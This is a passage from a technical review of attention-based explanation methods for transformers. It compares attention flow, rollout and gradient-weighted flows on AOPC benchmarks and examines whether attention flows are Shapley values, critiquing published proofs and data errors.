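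Rollout beats attention flow in all four columns, though on SST-2 activation the margin is only 0.002. There are no error estimates and BACE is a small dataset, so it's hard to say which of the other gaps would hold up if the test were repeated. The safest conclusion is that these tests show no advantage for attention flow over rollout, which takes much less computation.

Rollout isn't always a safe substitute, though. On MNIST (handwritten digits), it scored 0.358 for activation, compared with 0.324 for a random order and 0.862 for last-layer attention. Its pruning score was 115.2, much worse than the random order's 69.8. Attention flow might have the same problem because it uses the same adjusted weights, but Ali and colleagues did not test it on this dataset.

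Relevance propagation clearly performed best here, but later research has found problems with it too. You and colleagues report that its results can diverge from leave-one-out in transformers. They suggest this may be because the results are sensitive to how it divides credit between two quantities that the model multiplies together, and because errors arise when it passes relevance through softmax. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier versions for transformers ignored positional encoding and so failed to preserve total relevance. Attention flow's distance from relevance propagation is therefore its distance from a better but imperfect method.

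### Building up a text from its top tokens

Brandl and colleagues ran a similar test, which they call input reduction, in their study of human gaze. They fine-tuned BERT to classify sentiment and to find relations between entities. They then gradually gave it each sentence's tokens, ordered by various importance scores, and tracked the probability of the true label.

The orders from attention flow in BERT, RoBERTa and T5 performed about equally well. Brandl and colleagues had also trained a convolutional network and a shallow self-attention network from scratch on the same two tasks, and the orders from these networks' relevance scores did better than attention flow on both. Ordering the words by their probability in general English did worse than adding them at random.

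The scores from two unrelated models predicted BERT's behaviour better than BERT's own attention flow did. Brandl and colleagues suggest this is because those scores were more concentrated. On the sentiment task, the entropy of the relevance scores was 2.93 bits for the convolutional network and 2.16 for the self-attention network, compared with 3.57 for BERT's attention flow. A method that picks out a few decisive words will raise the probability quickly, while one that spreads its scores widely will add many unimportant words first.

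Concentration alone can't be enough, because a method could concentrate its scores on the wrong words. On the sentiment task, the convolutional network's scores put more adjectives first, while most of the other methods tended to start with nouns. Adjectives such as "dull" often express the opinion in a film review. The two small models had learned only the task, and their scores were based on the answer to it, whereas attention flow describes routes through a model that learned most of its attention patterns from general text.

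On the relation task, ranking words by human reading times did better than attention flow and was second only to the relevance scores from the shallow models. On the sentiment task, human reading times did about as well as the E-Z Reader, a model of eye movements that does not take sentiment into account.

### Capacities built from gradients

The tests so far favour methods that use the model's output over methods that use attention alone. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht combined the two by keeping the maximum-flow computation and changing the capacities. Let A be an attention weight in one head, and let ∇A be the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, which is the rate at which the output would rise if the weight increased slightly. They define three capacities for each edge:

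- **AF (attention flow):** the mean of A over the heads
- **GF (gradient flow):** the mean of max(∇A, 0) over the heads
- **AGF (attention times gradient flow):** the mean of max(A × ∇A, 0) over the heads

An invented example with two heads shows the difference. One edge has weights of 0.6 and 0.2 and gradients of −0.5 and 2. Another edge has weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and gradients of 0.1 and 0.

| Capacity | First edge | Second edge |
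|---|---|---|
| AF | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| GF | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| AGF | 0.2 | 0.025 |

Plain attention gives the two edges the same capacity. The gradients show that the output depends much more on the first edge, entirely because of its second head. GF gives an edge a high capacity if more attention would raise the output, even when almost no attention passes along it. AGF corrects for this by multiplying each weight by its gradient. The product roughly estimates how much the output would fall if the weight dropped to zero, so an edge needs both attention and influence to get a high capacity.

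GF and AGF both drop negative values, so they leave out evidence against the chosen class, such as the attention of 0.6 in the first head of the first edge. The capacities also no longer add up to 1 for each position, so flows can't be compared between texts.

### How AOPC works

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested these versions with AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. For a given percentage k of masked tokens, it is the average fall in the probability of the class that the model originally predicted:

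AOPC(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ [p(ŷ | xᵢ) − p(ŷ | xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾)].

Here N is the number of texts, xᵢ is a text, ŷ is its predicted class, and xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the same text with the top k% of its tokens masked. They repeated this for k = 10, 20, …, 90 and averaged the results.

In the running example, attention flow ranks the tokens 1, 3, 2. Suppose the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 for the full text, 0.80 with token 1 masked, and 0.75 with tokens 1 and 3 masked. The probability falls by 0.10 and 0.15, an average of 0.125. Suppose another method ranks the tokens 2, 3, 1, and the probability is 0.60 with token 2 masked and 0.50 with tokens 2 and 3 masked. The average fall is then 0.35, so the second ranking does better on this test.

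A higher AOPC is better when the test masks the tokens with the highest scores. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also masked the tokens with the lowest scores, where a lower AOPC is better because removing unimportant words should change little. They added a second measure, the average logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, which gives more weight to cases where the probability falls close to zero.

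### Results on five datasets

The test used five datasets: SST-2, IMDB film reviews, Yelp business reviews, Amazon product reviews, and AG News, whose articles fall into four topics. For each, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht explained the predictions of a version of BERT trained on that task. The table gives AOPC for masking the top tokens, and the last column gives the best result among the 11 other methods they compared.

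| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | AF | GF | AGF | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.412 | 0.427 | 0.405 |
| IMDB | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.491 | 0.498 | 0.371 |
| Yelp | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.396 | 0.429 | 0.443 |
| Amazon | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.421 | 0.439 | 0.434 |
| AG News | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.398 | 0.396 |

Attention flow beats rollout on four of the five datasets, by between 0.05 and 0.14. On IMDB it is 0.04 behind, and its score there is the lowest of all 16 methods. The second measure shows the same pattern. This is attention flow's best masking result against rollout in any of these tests, but rollout is a weak baseline here, since it also scores worse than raw attention on four datasets.

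The comparison has no random-order masking baseline, so it can't show how much any of the methods reveals about the model. On SST-2, for example, AF's 0.371 may be far above what random masking would give, or only slightly above it.

AF is also a joint flow whose definition has no residual term, so its results are only indirect evidence about the 2020 method. There is some doubt about whether AF really omits the residual term, because in Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's invented example network, every position places more than half of its weight on itself, as it would after the residual adjustment.

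The results for masking the lowest-scoring tokens are as follows.

| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | AF | GF | AGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.184 | 0.221 | 0.199 | 0.154 | 0.084 |
| IMDB | 0.151 | 0.123 | 0.061 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Yelp | 0.157 | 0.169 | 0.153 | 0.149 | 0.121 |
| Amazon | 0.129 | 0.171 | 0.388 | 0.130 | 0.092 |
| AG News | 0.101 | 0.117 | 0.106 | 0.090 | 0.037 |

AF's Amazon results in this test, 0.388 for AOPC and −1.923 for the log measure, are almost certainly a mistake. They are identical to its results for masking the top tokens, which would mean that removing the least important words did exactly as much damage as removing the most important ones. No other method scores above 0.174 on Amazon in this test. The same figures appear in the February 2025 preprint and in the version published at the ACL conference that July, which added two methods to the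 tables. AF beats rollout on all four other datasets, including IMDB.

The same paper may contain a second copying error. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also measured how well the model classified the texts after masking, with four accuracy measures on each of the five datasets. Raw attention and a gradient-based method called Grads have the same value in 19 of these 20 cases, although their AOPC results differ clearly, for instance 0.353 and 0.405 on Amazon. Two different rankings would be very unlikely to produce so many identical values.

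Where the accuracy table can be used, its F1 scores rank AF and rollout differently from AOPC on two of the five datasets. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds. A lower F1 after masking indicates a better explanation. On IMDB, F1 was 0.65 with AF's top tokens masked and 0.74 with rollout's, so AF did better, although it lost on AOPC. On AG News, F1 was 0.64 for AF and 0.61 for rollout, so AF did worse, although it won on AOPC.

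### How much gradients improve the scores

AGF beats AF on every dataset in both tables, and GF beats AF everywhere except when masking the top tokens on Yelp, where it is 0.002 behind. AGF has the highest AOPC of all 16 methods on four datasets. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found that AGF's lead over the best competing method was statistically significant on every dataset except Yelp.

On Yelp, PartialLRP, a form of relevance propagation, and AttCAT, which combines attention, gradients and the token vectors, both do better than AGF, with 0.443 and 0.431. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest that slang and typing errors in the reviews caused this, but they did not test it. Their explanation would also have to account for why the same errors did less harm to PartialLRP and AttCAT.

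The three capacities gave different results on the example sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart". AF spread its scores almost evenly and missed "smart", while GF and AGF both highlighted "smart" and "cute". Azarkhalili and Libbrecht count this as a success for the gradients. The example shows that the GF and AGF scores match what a reader would expect, but not that the model relied on those words.

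The gain doesn't prove that maximum flow is a good way to use gradients. AttCAT has no flow computation, yet its AOPC is within 0.022 of AGF's on SST-2, Yelp, Amazon and AG News. AGF is far ahead only on IMDB, where it scores 0.498 against AttCAT's 0.371. Testing the flow's contribution would require keeping the AGF weights and replacing the maximum-flow step with something simpler, such as the matrix product used in rollout.

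### The same weights without maximum flow

*PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) makes nearly this comparison possible. It uses the same attention graph and the same three kinds of edge weight, but scores tokens with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. In PageRank, a walker moves through the graph at random and is more likely to follow edges with high weights. At each step, the walker also has a 15% chance of jumping to a random node. A token's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run.

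Their tables leave out attention flow, GF and AGF, even though two of the three researchers had proposed the gradient versions a year earlier. But the 13 methods in both papers have identical AOPC figures, which indicates that the tests are comparable. This table shows the two sets of results side by side for masking the top tokens.

| Dataset | Plain attention, maximum flow | Plain attention, PageRank | Attention times gradient, maximum flow | Attention times gradient, PageRank |
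|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.371 | 0.372 | 0.427 | 0.412 |
| IMDB | 0.313 | 0.361 | 0.498 | 0.380 |
| Yelp | 0.398 | 0.394 | 0.429 | 0.437 |
| Amazon | 0.388 | 0.387 | 0.439 | 0.443 |
| AG News | 0.352 | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.402 |

The two algorithms differ by at most 0.015 on every dataset except IMDB when the weights are attention times gradient. With plain attention, they are almost identical on SST-2, Yelp and Amazon. Adding the gradient improves both algorithms on all five datasets, usually by more than the difference between the algorithms. Most of AGF's advantage over plain attention flow therefore seems to come from the gradients rather than maximum flow.

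IMDB is the exception. Maximum flow does much better than PageRank there with gradients, but worse without them. IMDB has by far the longest texts of the five datasets, so length might be involved, but one dataset can't establish that. Azarkhalili and colleagues examined length with ModernBERT, a newer encoder for long texts. Raw attention's AOPC fell from 0.335 on the shortest IMDB reviews to 0.283 over the full range, while PageRank with attention times gradient fell from 0.417 to 0.378. They did not test any version of attention flow this way, so its behaviour on long texts remains unexplained.

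## Are attention flows Shapley values?

A joint flow within one layer gives Shapley values, but only for a payoff function built from that flow. The same construction turns any list of numbers into Shapley values, so the result doesn't distinguish attention flow from other scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky offered the connection as a reason to use attention flow, because Shapley values satisfy a well-known set of conditions for dividing credit. Two later papers found problems in the original proof. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proofs of two companion results, about attention weights and leave-one-out scores, also have gaps.

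### How the Shapley value divides credit

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides the proceeds of joint work among the people who contributed. It applies to a cooperative game, which consists of a set N of n players and a payoff function v. The function assigns a number v(S) to every group of players S, called a coalition, and assigns 0 to the empty group. To explain a model's prediction, one can treat the tokens as players and let v(S) be some property of the prediction when something uninformative replaces the tokens outside S.

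A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the amount by which the payoff changes when the player joins. It usually depends on who is already there. The Shapley value averages it over every order in which the players could join:

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where R runs over all n! orders and P is the set of players who come before player i in order R.

Suppose a sentiment model reads "really good", and the payoff is the rise in the probability of "positive" compared with a blank text. "Really" alone raises that probability by 0.1, "good" alone by 0.5, and both together by 0.8.

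| Order of joining | Contribution of "really" | Contribution of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "really", then "good" | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| "good", then "really" | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Leave-one-out scores use only the last place in the order, which gives 0.3 for "really" and 0.7 for "good".

The drawback of the Shapley value is that it takes a lot of computation. A text of 20 tokens has 2²⁰ coalitions, or more than a million, and each may need its own run of the model. Researchers usually estimate the average from a random sample of orders, which can be imprecise. A score that equals a Shapley value exactly without so many runs would be useful, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that attention flow is one.

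### The four axioms

Shapley values are popular because of four properties, usually called axioms:

- **Efficiency:** The players' values add up to v(N), the payoff of the full group. In the example, 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.
- **Symmetry:** Two players who make the same contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them have the same value.
- **Null player:** A player who never changes the payoff of any coalition has a value of 0.
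- **Additivity:** If the payoff is the sum of two payoff functions, each player's value is the sum of its values in the two games.

*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) restates Shapley's theorem that a rule for dividing payoffs satisfies all four axioms if and only if it is the Shapley value.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky list symmetry, null player and additivity as the conditions for a fair division and write that only the Shapley value meets them. They mention efficiency separately. But the three conditions don't single out the Shapley value, because leave-one-out also meets them. It gives a null player 0, gives interchangeable players equal scores, and adds up correctly across games. It fails only efficiency, since its scores of 0.3 and 0.7 add up to 1.0 when the payoff is 0.8.

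According to the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Shapley's own list also had three axioms, but its efficiency axiom was broader. If a group of players determines the payoff by itself, the axiom requires the whole payoff to go to that group, so null players get nothing. The slip in the 2021 paper matters little, because its proofs invoke efficiency wherever it is required.

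### The three propositions of 2021

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked, for each of three kinds of score, whether some game exists in which those scores are the Shapley values. They gave these answers:

1. **Attention weights:** If one player receives more attention than another, no such game exists.
2. **Attention flow:** If all players are in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow, each player's outflow in a joint maximum flow is its Shapley value.
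3. **Leave-one-out scores:** No such game exists, provided that some player matters to at least one coalition smaller than the group of all the others.

They describe the exceptions to the results on attention weights and leave-one-out scores as degenerate cases that hardly occur in practice.

The proof for attention flow is short:

1. Run a maximum-flow algorithm once on the whole attention graph. Call the result f.
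2. Let v(S) be the value of the flow when only the tokens in S may carry any.
3. Tokens in the same layer have no edges between them, so blocking one token leaves the outflow of the others unchanged.
4. A token therefore adds its own outflow to the payoff of every coalition it joins.
5. The average of these identical contributions is the outflow, so the outflow is the Shapley value.

Restricting the players to one layer prevents double counting. If the players in the running example included both the middle positions and the input tokens, each unit of flow would pass through two players. The players' outflows would then add up to 2, while the total flow is 1, so efficiency would fail.

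The last two steps follow from the earlier ones, so the proof depends on whether blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged, and on whether the algorithm in the first step has only one possible result.

### Tokens that compete for capacity

Metzger and colleagues objected that tokens in the same layer can interfere with each other even without an edge between them, because their flows may need the same edge higher up. In their counterexample, a position attends to two tokens with weight 0.5 each, and a position in the layer above attends to that position with weight 0.5. Either token can send a flow of 0.5 on its own, but the two together can't send more than 0.5.

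If we compute the maximum flow separately for every coalition, the payoff is 0.5 for either token alone and 0.5 for both together. Whichever token joins first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so both Shapley values are 0.25. However, a single run of a maximum-flow algorithm may route all 0.5 from one token and none from the other. Metzger and colleagues conclude that the scores may then violate symmetry.

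The running example has the same kind of competition. The name "recomputed flow game" is convenient for the game in which v(S) is the maximum flow with only the tokens in S open. In this game, token 1 contributes the following amounts:

| Tokens already in the coalition | Flow without token 1 | Flow with token 1 | Contribution of token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
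| Token 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Tokens 2 and 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The four contributions fall because tokens 2 and 3 can use capacity that token 1 leaves free. They would be equal if blocking one token left the flows from the others unchanged. Suppose a joint flow carries 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for tokens 1, 2 and 3. Blocking token 1 and recomputing the flow lowers the total only from 1.0 to 0.8, because tokens 2 and 3 make up half of the lost 0.4.

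Whether the counterexample refutes the proof depends on what v(S) means. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define it as the value of the flow "when only permitting flow through players in the coalition", which sounds like a new computation for each coalition. If so, the counterexample is decisive. But their proof says that the flow is calculated only once, on the entire graph, and not for each subgraph. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht follow this second reading and write the payoff as a sum of outflows taken from one fixed flow:

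v(S) = Σ f_out(i), for all i in S.

Here f_out(i) is the outflow of token i in the flow f. Blocking a token now means omitting its outflow from the sum, so the other tokens' outflows can't change. The counterexample doesn't apply to this version of the proof.

The symmetry objection also fails on this reading. If the algorithm gives one of the two competing tokens 0.5 and the other 0, those scores are also their payoffs as single-player coalitions. The tokens therefore aren't interchangeable in this game, and the axiom doesn't require equal scores. But they are interchangeable in the network, and their scores differ only because of the route the algorithm chose, so satisfying the axiom doesn't protect a user from arbitrary scores.

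Computing the flow only once thus makes the proof work by changing what the payoff v(S) measures. In the recomputed flow game, v(S) is how much the tokens in S could send if the others were closed, whereas in the fixed-flow game it is only the part of one existing solution that passes through those tokens.

### Many maximum flows

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht raised a different objection, which applies even if the flow is computed once. A network can have more than one maximum flow, with the same total but different amounts passing through each token. Finding a maximum flow is a linear optimisation problem, so if there are two maximum flows, any weighted average of them is also a maximum flow, and there are infinitely many. They concluded that the scores in the 2021 paper are not well defined.

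The running example shows how large the differences can be. The edges at the output position have capacities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a joint maximum flow fills all three for a total of 1. Each middle position can then divide what it receives in any way that respects the capacities below it. Four of the possible results are:

| Joint maximum flow | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
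| Sends as much as possible through token 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sends as much as possible through token 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Sends as much as possible through token 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Divides flow in proportion to the weights | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Each token scores highest in at least one joint maximum flow. Across all such flows, token 1's score ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, token 2's from 0 to 0.5, and token 3's from 0 to 0.6. Token 1's score can't fall below 0.2 because middle position 1 has to pass on 0.6 and can send at most 0.1 to token 2 and 0.3 to token 3.

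The upper limits (0.8, 0.5 and 0.6) are the separate flow scores. A token's lower limit is how much the total flow would fall if we closed that token and recomputed. A token's range is wider when other tokens can replace more of its flow.

In a saturated network, the ranges are as wide as possible. In the earlier network with ten tokens, four layers and perfectly even attention, any single token can carry the entire flow of 1. One joint maximum flow gives token 1 a score of 1 and the rest 0, and another does the same for token 7. Weighted averages of such flows can produce any list of ten nonnegative numbers that sums to 1, so the joint scores depend entirely on which maximum flow the algorithm returns. A one-layer network, by contrast, has only one maximum flow.

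Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also tested for the problem by solving a synthetic network with three tokens and four layers twice, once with the edges pointing down and once with them pointing up. The two solutions had the same total flow but different flows on individual edges. They repeated this with various numbers of tokens and layers, and the two flows always differed. The token scores also differed between the two directions for every sentence they tried, whether they used plain attention or gradients as capacities. These tests used flows from all top-layer positions at once, but the table above shows that the problem remains with a single output position.

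From this they argue that the scores cannot be Shapley values, since Shapley values are unique. This goes slightly too far, because the Shapley value is unique only for a given payoff function, and in the fixed-flow game each maximum flow defines its own payoff function. The flows that give (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) define different games, and each list is the unique Shapley value of its own game. The proposition therefore holds for any maximum flow, but it doesn't determine which one to use, and the phrase "the attention flow" has no single meaning.

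Two programs that analyse the same transformer and text can return different flows, and so different payoffs and scores. This is still a serious problem for the original argument, in which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky contrast Shapley values with attention weights. Critics had faulted attention weights because very different weights can produce the same prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky write that there can be no alternative set of Shapley values for a given input and payoff.

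The separate flows of 2020 avoid this difficulty, because their scores are the sizes of maximum flows, not the amounts on particular routes.

### Rollout is also a maximum flow

The proportional division in the last row of the table, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), is the rollout result for the running example. With one output position, rollout always describes a joint maximum flow.

To see why, send an amount of 1 out of the output position and let every position pass on what it receives in proportion to its attention weights. In the running example, the amounts on the lower edges are:

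| Middle position | Amount received | Sent to token 1 (capacity) | Sent to token 2 (capacity) | Sent to token 3 (capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 (0.6) | 0.06 (0.1) | 0.18 (0.3) |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.03 (0.1) | 0.21 (0.7) | 0.06 (0.2) |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 (0.1) | 0.03 (0.3) | 0.06 (0.6) |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The argument for any number of layers has three steps:

1. **Conservation:** The weights of each position sum to 1, so every position sends on exactly what it received.
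2. **Capacity:** No position can receive more than 1 in total. An edge carries the amount received times the edge's weight, which is never more than the weight itself.
3. **Maximum:** The flow has a value of 1, which is also the total capacity of the edges at the output position, so no flow can be larger.

Abnar and Zuidema defined rollout with weights of this kind, so the argument covers their version. It also holds for decoders, because each row still sums to 1 with the causal mask.

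Ethayarajh and Jurafsky write that rollout values cannot be Shapley values, and that a trivial extension of their proof about attention weights would show this. Their result about flow contradicts that claim. If each token's outflow in a joint maximum flow is its Shapley value, and rollout is such a flow, then rollout scores are Shapley values in the same game. Neither of the two published critiques mentions this contradiction, although showing it requires only the definition of rollout and the rules of a flow network.

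Rollout can break the capacity limit if flow starts from all top-layer positions at once instead of from a single output position. In the earlier version of the example with three output positions, middle position 1 would receive 1.1 and send 0.66 to token 1 through an edge with a capacity of 0.6. The 2021 paper doesn't define the source and sink of its network precisely, so it isn't certain which version it uses. But the result about flow doesn't distinguish between the versions, so it should hold for the single output position too.

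### Any list of numbers is a list of Shapley values

In the fixed-flow game, each player has a number, and a coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) calls a game additive if the combined payoff of any two groups with no members in common is the sum of their separate payoffs. *A Measure of Synergy in Coalitions* (2014) calls this a "game of dummies", where a dummy is a player who produces the same amount regardless of teammates.

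In such a game, a player's Shapley value is the amount it adds to every coalition, because its average contribution is that same amount. *Technical Note* (2020), which reviews the properties of Shapley values for machine learning, lists this as the dummy property, under which a player who doesn't interact with the others receives exactly what it earns alone.

The argument also works in reverse. Take any numbers x₁, …, xₙ, and define the payoff as

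v(S) = Σ xᵢ, for all i in S.

Player i adds xᵢ to the payoff of every coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is xᵢ, and all four axioms hold. For example, if the payoff is the total number of letters in a coalition's words, the Shapley value of "key" is 3 and that of "cabinets" is 8. These values are not evidence that "cabinets" matters more to a model's prediction.

The result about attention flow has the same structure, with outflows in place of letters, so the last steps of the proof use neither maximum flow nor attention. A flow far below the maximum or a set of random numbers would pass the same test. Metzger and colleagues came close to this point when they replaced the joint flow with a payoff that adds up the members' separate flows, and called the resulting link to Shapley values trivial. They did not apply the observation to the claims about attention weights and leave-one-out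 scores, and no other published response appears to have done so.

### The claim about attention weights

If any list of numbers can be the Shapley values of some game, then so can any list of attention weights. In that case, the proposition that no game has attention weights as its Shapley values is false as stated. The error is in how the proof uses efficiency.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky first suppose that attention weights are Shapley values. A player's value must then be the total attention it receives, and by efficiency the payoff must be the sum of all attention weights. A player that attends to others distributes weights that sum to 1, so it adds 1 to every coalition and has a value of 1. A player that attends to nobody, such as an input token, adds 0 and has a value of 0, because the attention it received goes to other players when it is absent. In both cases, this value conflicts with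 the attention the player actually receives, unless every player receives the same amount.

However, efficiency determines only the payoff of the full group, and the calculation needs the payoffs of smaller coalitions. The proof defines these by counting the attention from a coalition's members. Counting the attention to those members instead gives the full group the same payoff but leads to a different result.

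Layer 1 of the running example illustrates this. Treat each of the three positions as one player that both pays and receives attention.

| Payoff of a coalition | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention paid by its members | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Attention received by its members | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

Each row gives the Shapley values of one game. The first row uses the game in the proof, and its values don't match the attention received. The second uses an additive game whose Shapley values equal the attention received. The proof therefore rules out only one payoff function, not all of them as stated in the proposition.

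### The claim about leave-one-out scores

The same construction gives a game for any list of leave-one-out scores. The proposition then fails even if both sets of scores must come from a single game, because leave-one-out scores and Shapley values always agree in an additive game. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* defines the dual of a game, in which a coalition's payoff is what the full group would lose without it. A player's leave-one-out score is therefore its payoff alone in the dual game. An additive game is its own dual, so a player's leave-one-out score equals its payoff alone in the original game, which is also its Shapley value.

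The published proof splits the Shapley value into two parts. The first comes from the orders in which player i is not last, and the second from the orders in which it is last:

φᵢ = (part from orders where i is not last) + LOOᵢ / n,

where LOOᵢ is the leave-one-out score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume that the first part is not zero and conclude that φᵢ and LOOᵢ must differ. But for the two to be equal, the first part doesn't have to be zero. It has to equal (1 − 1/n) × LOOᵢ. In an additive game with three players, a player with a leave-one-out score of 0.6 gets 0.4 from the first part and 0.2 from the second, which add up to 0.6.

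For two players A and B, equality requires an additive game, because

φ_A − LOO_A = [v({A}) + v({B}) − v({A, B})] / 2,

which is zero only if the payoffs add up. With three or more players, the scores can also agree when the players do interact. Suppose any single player earns 1, any pair earns 4, and all three earn 6. The first player to join adds 1, the second adds 3 and the third adds 2. The average is 2, which is also each player's leave-one-out score.

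The proposition's practical warning is still correct. Words in a sentence usually interact, and leave-one-out scores can then be far from the Shapley values. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that when two words duplicate each other, both can have a leave-one-out score of 0 while their Shapley values are equal and above zero. If the payoff is 1 whenever at least one of the two is present, each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

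*The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes the opposite case, in which the payoff is 1 if every player is present and 0 otherwise. Each player has a leave-one-out score of 1 because every player is essential, so the scores of ten players add up to 10 when the payoff is only 1. Their Shapley values are 0.1 each. Leave-one-out gives too little total credit when players duplicate each other and too much when they depend on each other.

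### Limits on the payoff

A natural defence of the 2021 paper is that it was never meant to allow arbitrary payoffs. Its definitions describe the payoff as reflecting some quality of the model's prediction, such as its correctness or the model's confidence, which would exclude a game about the number of letters in a word.

The definition doesn't fix the proofs, though, because none of them uses it. The negative results are meant to rule out every game, whatever its payoff. If the payoff had to come from the model's predictions on partly blanked-out texts, whether leave-one-out scores equal Shapley values would depend on the model. They would be equal for a classifier that adds up a score for each word, with the total score as the payoff, but generally not for one that responds to combinations such as "not good".

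The restriction, if strict enough to exclude the additive game built from attention weights, would probably also exclude the one built from attention flow. A fixed flow comes from the attention weights of one run on the full text, and v(S) is the sum of some of its outflows. The model never receives a text that contains only the tokens in S.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky don't appear to have replied to either published objection, and their paper's record in the ACL Anthology, the publisher's online archive, lists no correction. Two of the critics, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, propose a way to select a single maximum flow and prove that its outflows are Shapley values. Their proof reuses the 2021 paper's reasoning almost unchanged, including the step in which the flow is computed once and blocking one token doesn't affect the others.

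## What would the Shapley result show about a model?

A Shapley value divides a payoff among players, so it is only as informative about a model as the payoff it divides. Two papers have repaired the 2021 result in mathematically sound ways, but in both the payoff is a sum of scores the method has already computed. The recomputed flow game has a more meaningful payoff, the maximum flow that each coalition of tokens could send. But its exact Shapley values take far longer to compute, and its payoff still doesn't depend on what the model predicts.

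### Adding up separate flows

Metzger and colleagues compute a separate maximum flow Fᵢ for each token i and define the payoff of a coalition as

v(S) = Σ Fᵢ, for all i in S.

Token i adds Fᵢ to every coalition it joins, so Fᵢ is its Shapley value. This avoids both objections to the original proof, because flows computed separately can't use up each other's capacity, and the size of a maximum flow is unique even when several routes achieve it. Metzger and colleagues call the correspondence trivial and rely on their experiments to show that the scores are useful.

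However, this payoff no longer describes a flow the network could carry. In the running example, it is 1.3 for tokens 1 and 2 and 1.9 for all three, although the edges at the output position can carry only 1 in total. The payoff for all three tokens also depends on depth, rising to 2.7 with three layers instead of two and to 2.8 with four. The scores add up to the payoff of the full group, as efficiency requires, but only because Metzger and colleagues define that payoff as the sum of the scores.

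### How the log barrier selects one flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht keep the joint flow and add a rule for choosing among the many maximum flows. The rule uses a log barrier, a standard tool of optimisation, and works as follows:

1. Add an edge from the sink back to the source, so that the flow circulates. Give this edge a cost of −1 per unit and every other edge a cost of 0. The circulation with the lowest cost is then a maximum flow.
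2. Add a penalty that grows without limit as any edge gets close to empty or full: −μ Σₑ [log fₑ + log(uₑ − fₑ)]. Here fₑ is the flow on edge e, uₑ is its capacity, and μ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty.
3. Find the flow with the lowest cost plus penalty. Only one flow can have it. If two different flows tied for the lowest total, their average would have a smaller penalty and so an even lower total.
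4. Choose a small μ, so that the penalty hardly reduces the flow. To come within ε of the maximum in a network with m edges, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht set μ to at most ε/(2m).

A small invented network shows the effect. Tokens A and B connect to the same position through edges with capacities of 0.5 and 0.2, and a single edge with a capacity of 0.5 connects that position to the output. The maximum flow is 0.5, and B's part of it can be anything from 0 to 0.2. The barrier selects these flows:

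| μ | Token A | Token B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.108 | 0.408 |
| 0.01 | 0.367 | 0.123 | 0.490 |
| 0.001 | 0.374 | 0.125 | 0.499 |
| Limit as μ approaches 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.500 |

The limit is the analytic centre of the set of maximum flows, a property that *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) describes as well known. The analytic centre is the point that stays as far as possible from all the limits at once, measured by the product of the distances. If B carries y, then A carries 0.5 − y and has y to spare, while B has 0.2 − y to spare. The barrier therefore maximises

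(0.5 − y) × y × y × (0.2 − y),

which gives y = 0.125.

This calculation leaves out the high-capacity edges that join the tokens to the super-sink, although the penalty also applies to them. With them included, the limit is about 0.36 for A and 0.14 for B. The scores therefore depend partly on edges that can never restrict the flow and exist only to set up the computation.

The barrier solves the problem of arbitrary routes. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht report that the scores for their example sentence were the same whether the edges pointed up or down. Tokens with identical connections also get equal scores, because swapping them leaves the problem unchanged and the problem has only one solution. In Metzger and colleagues' counterexample, where two tokens share a capacity of 0.5, each would get 0.25.

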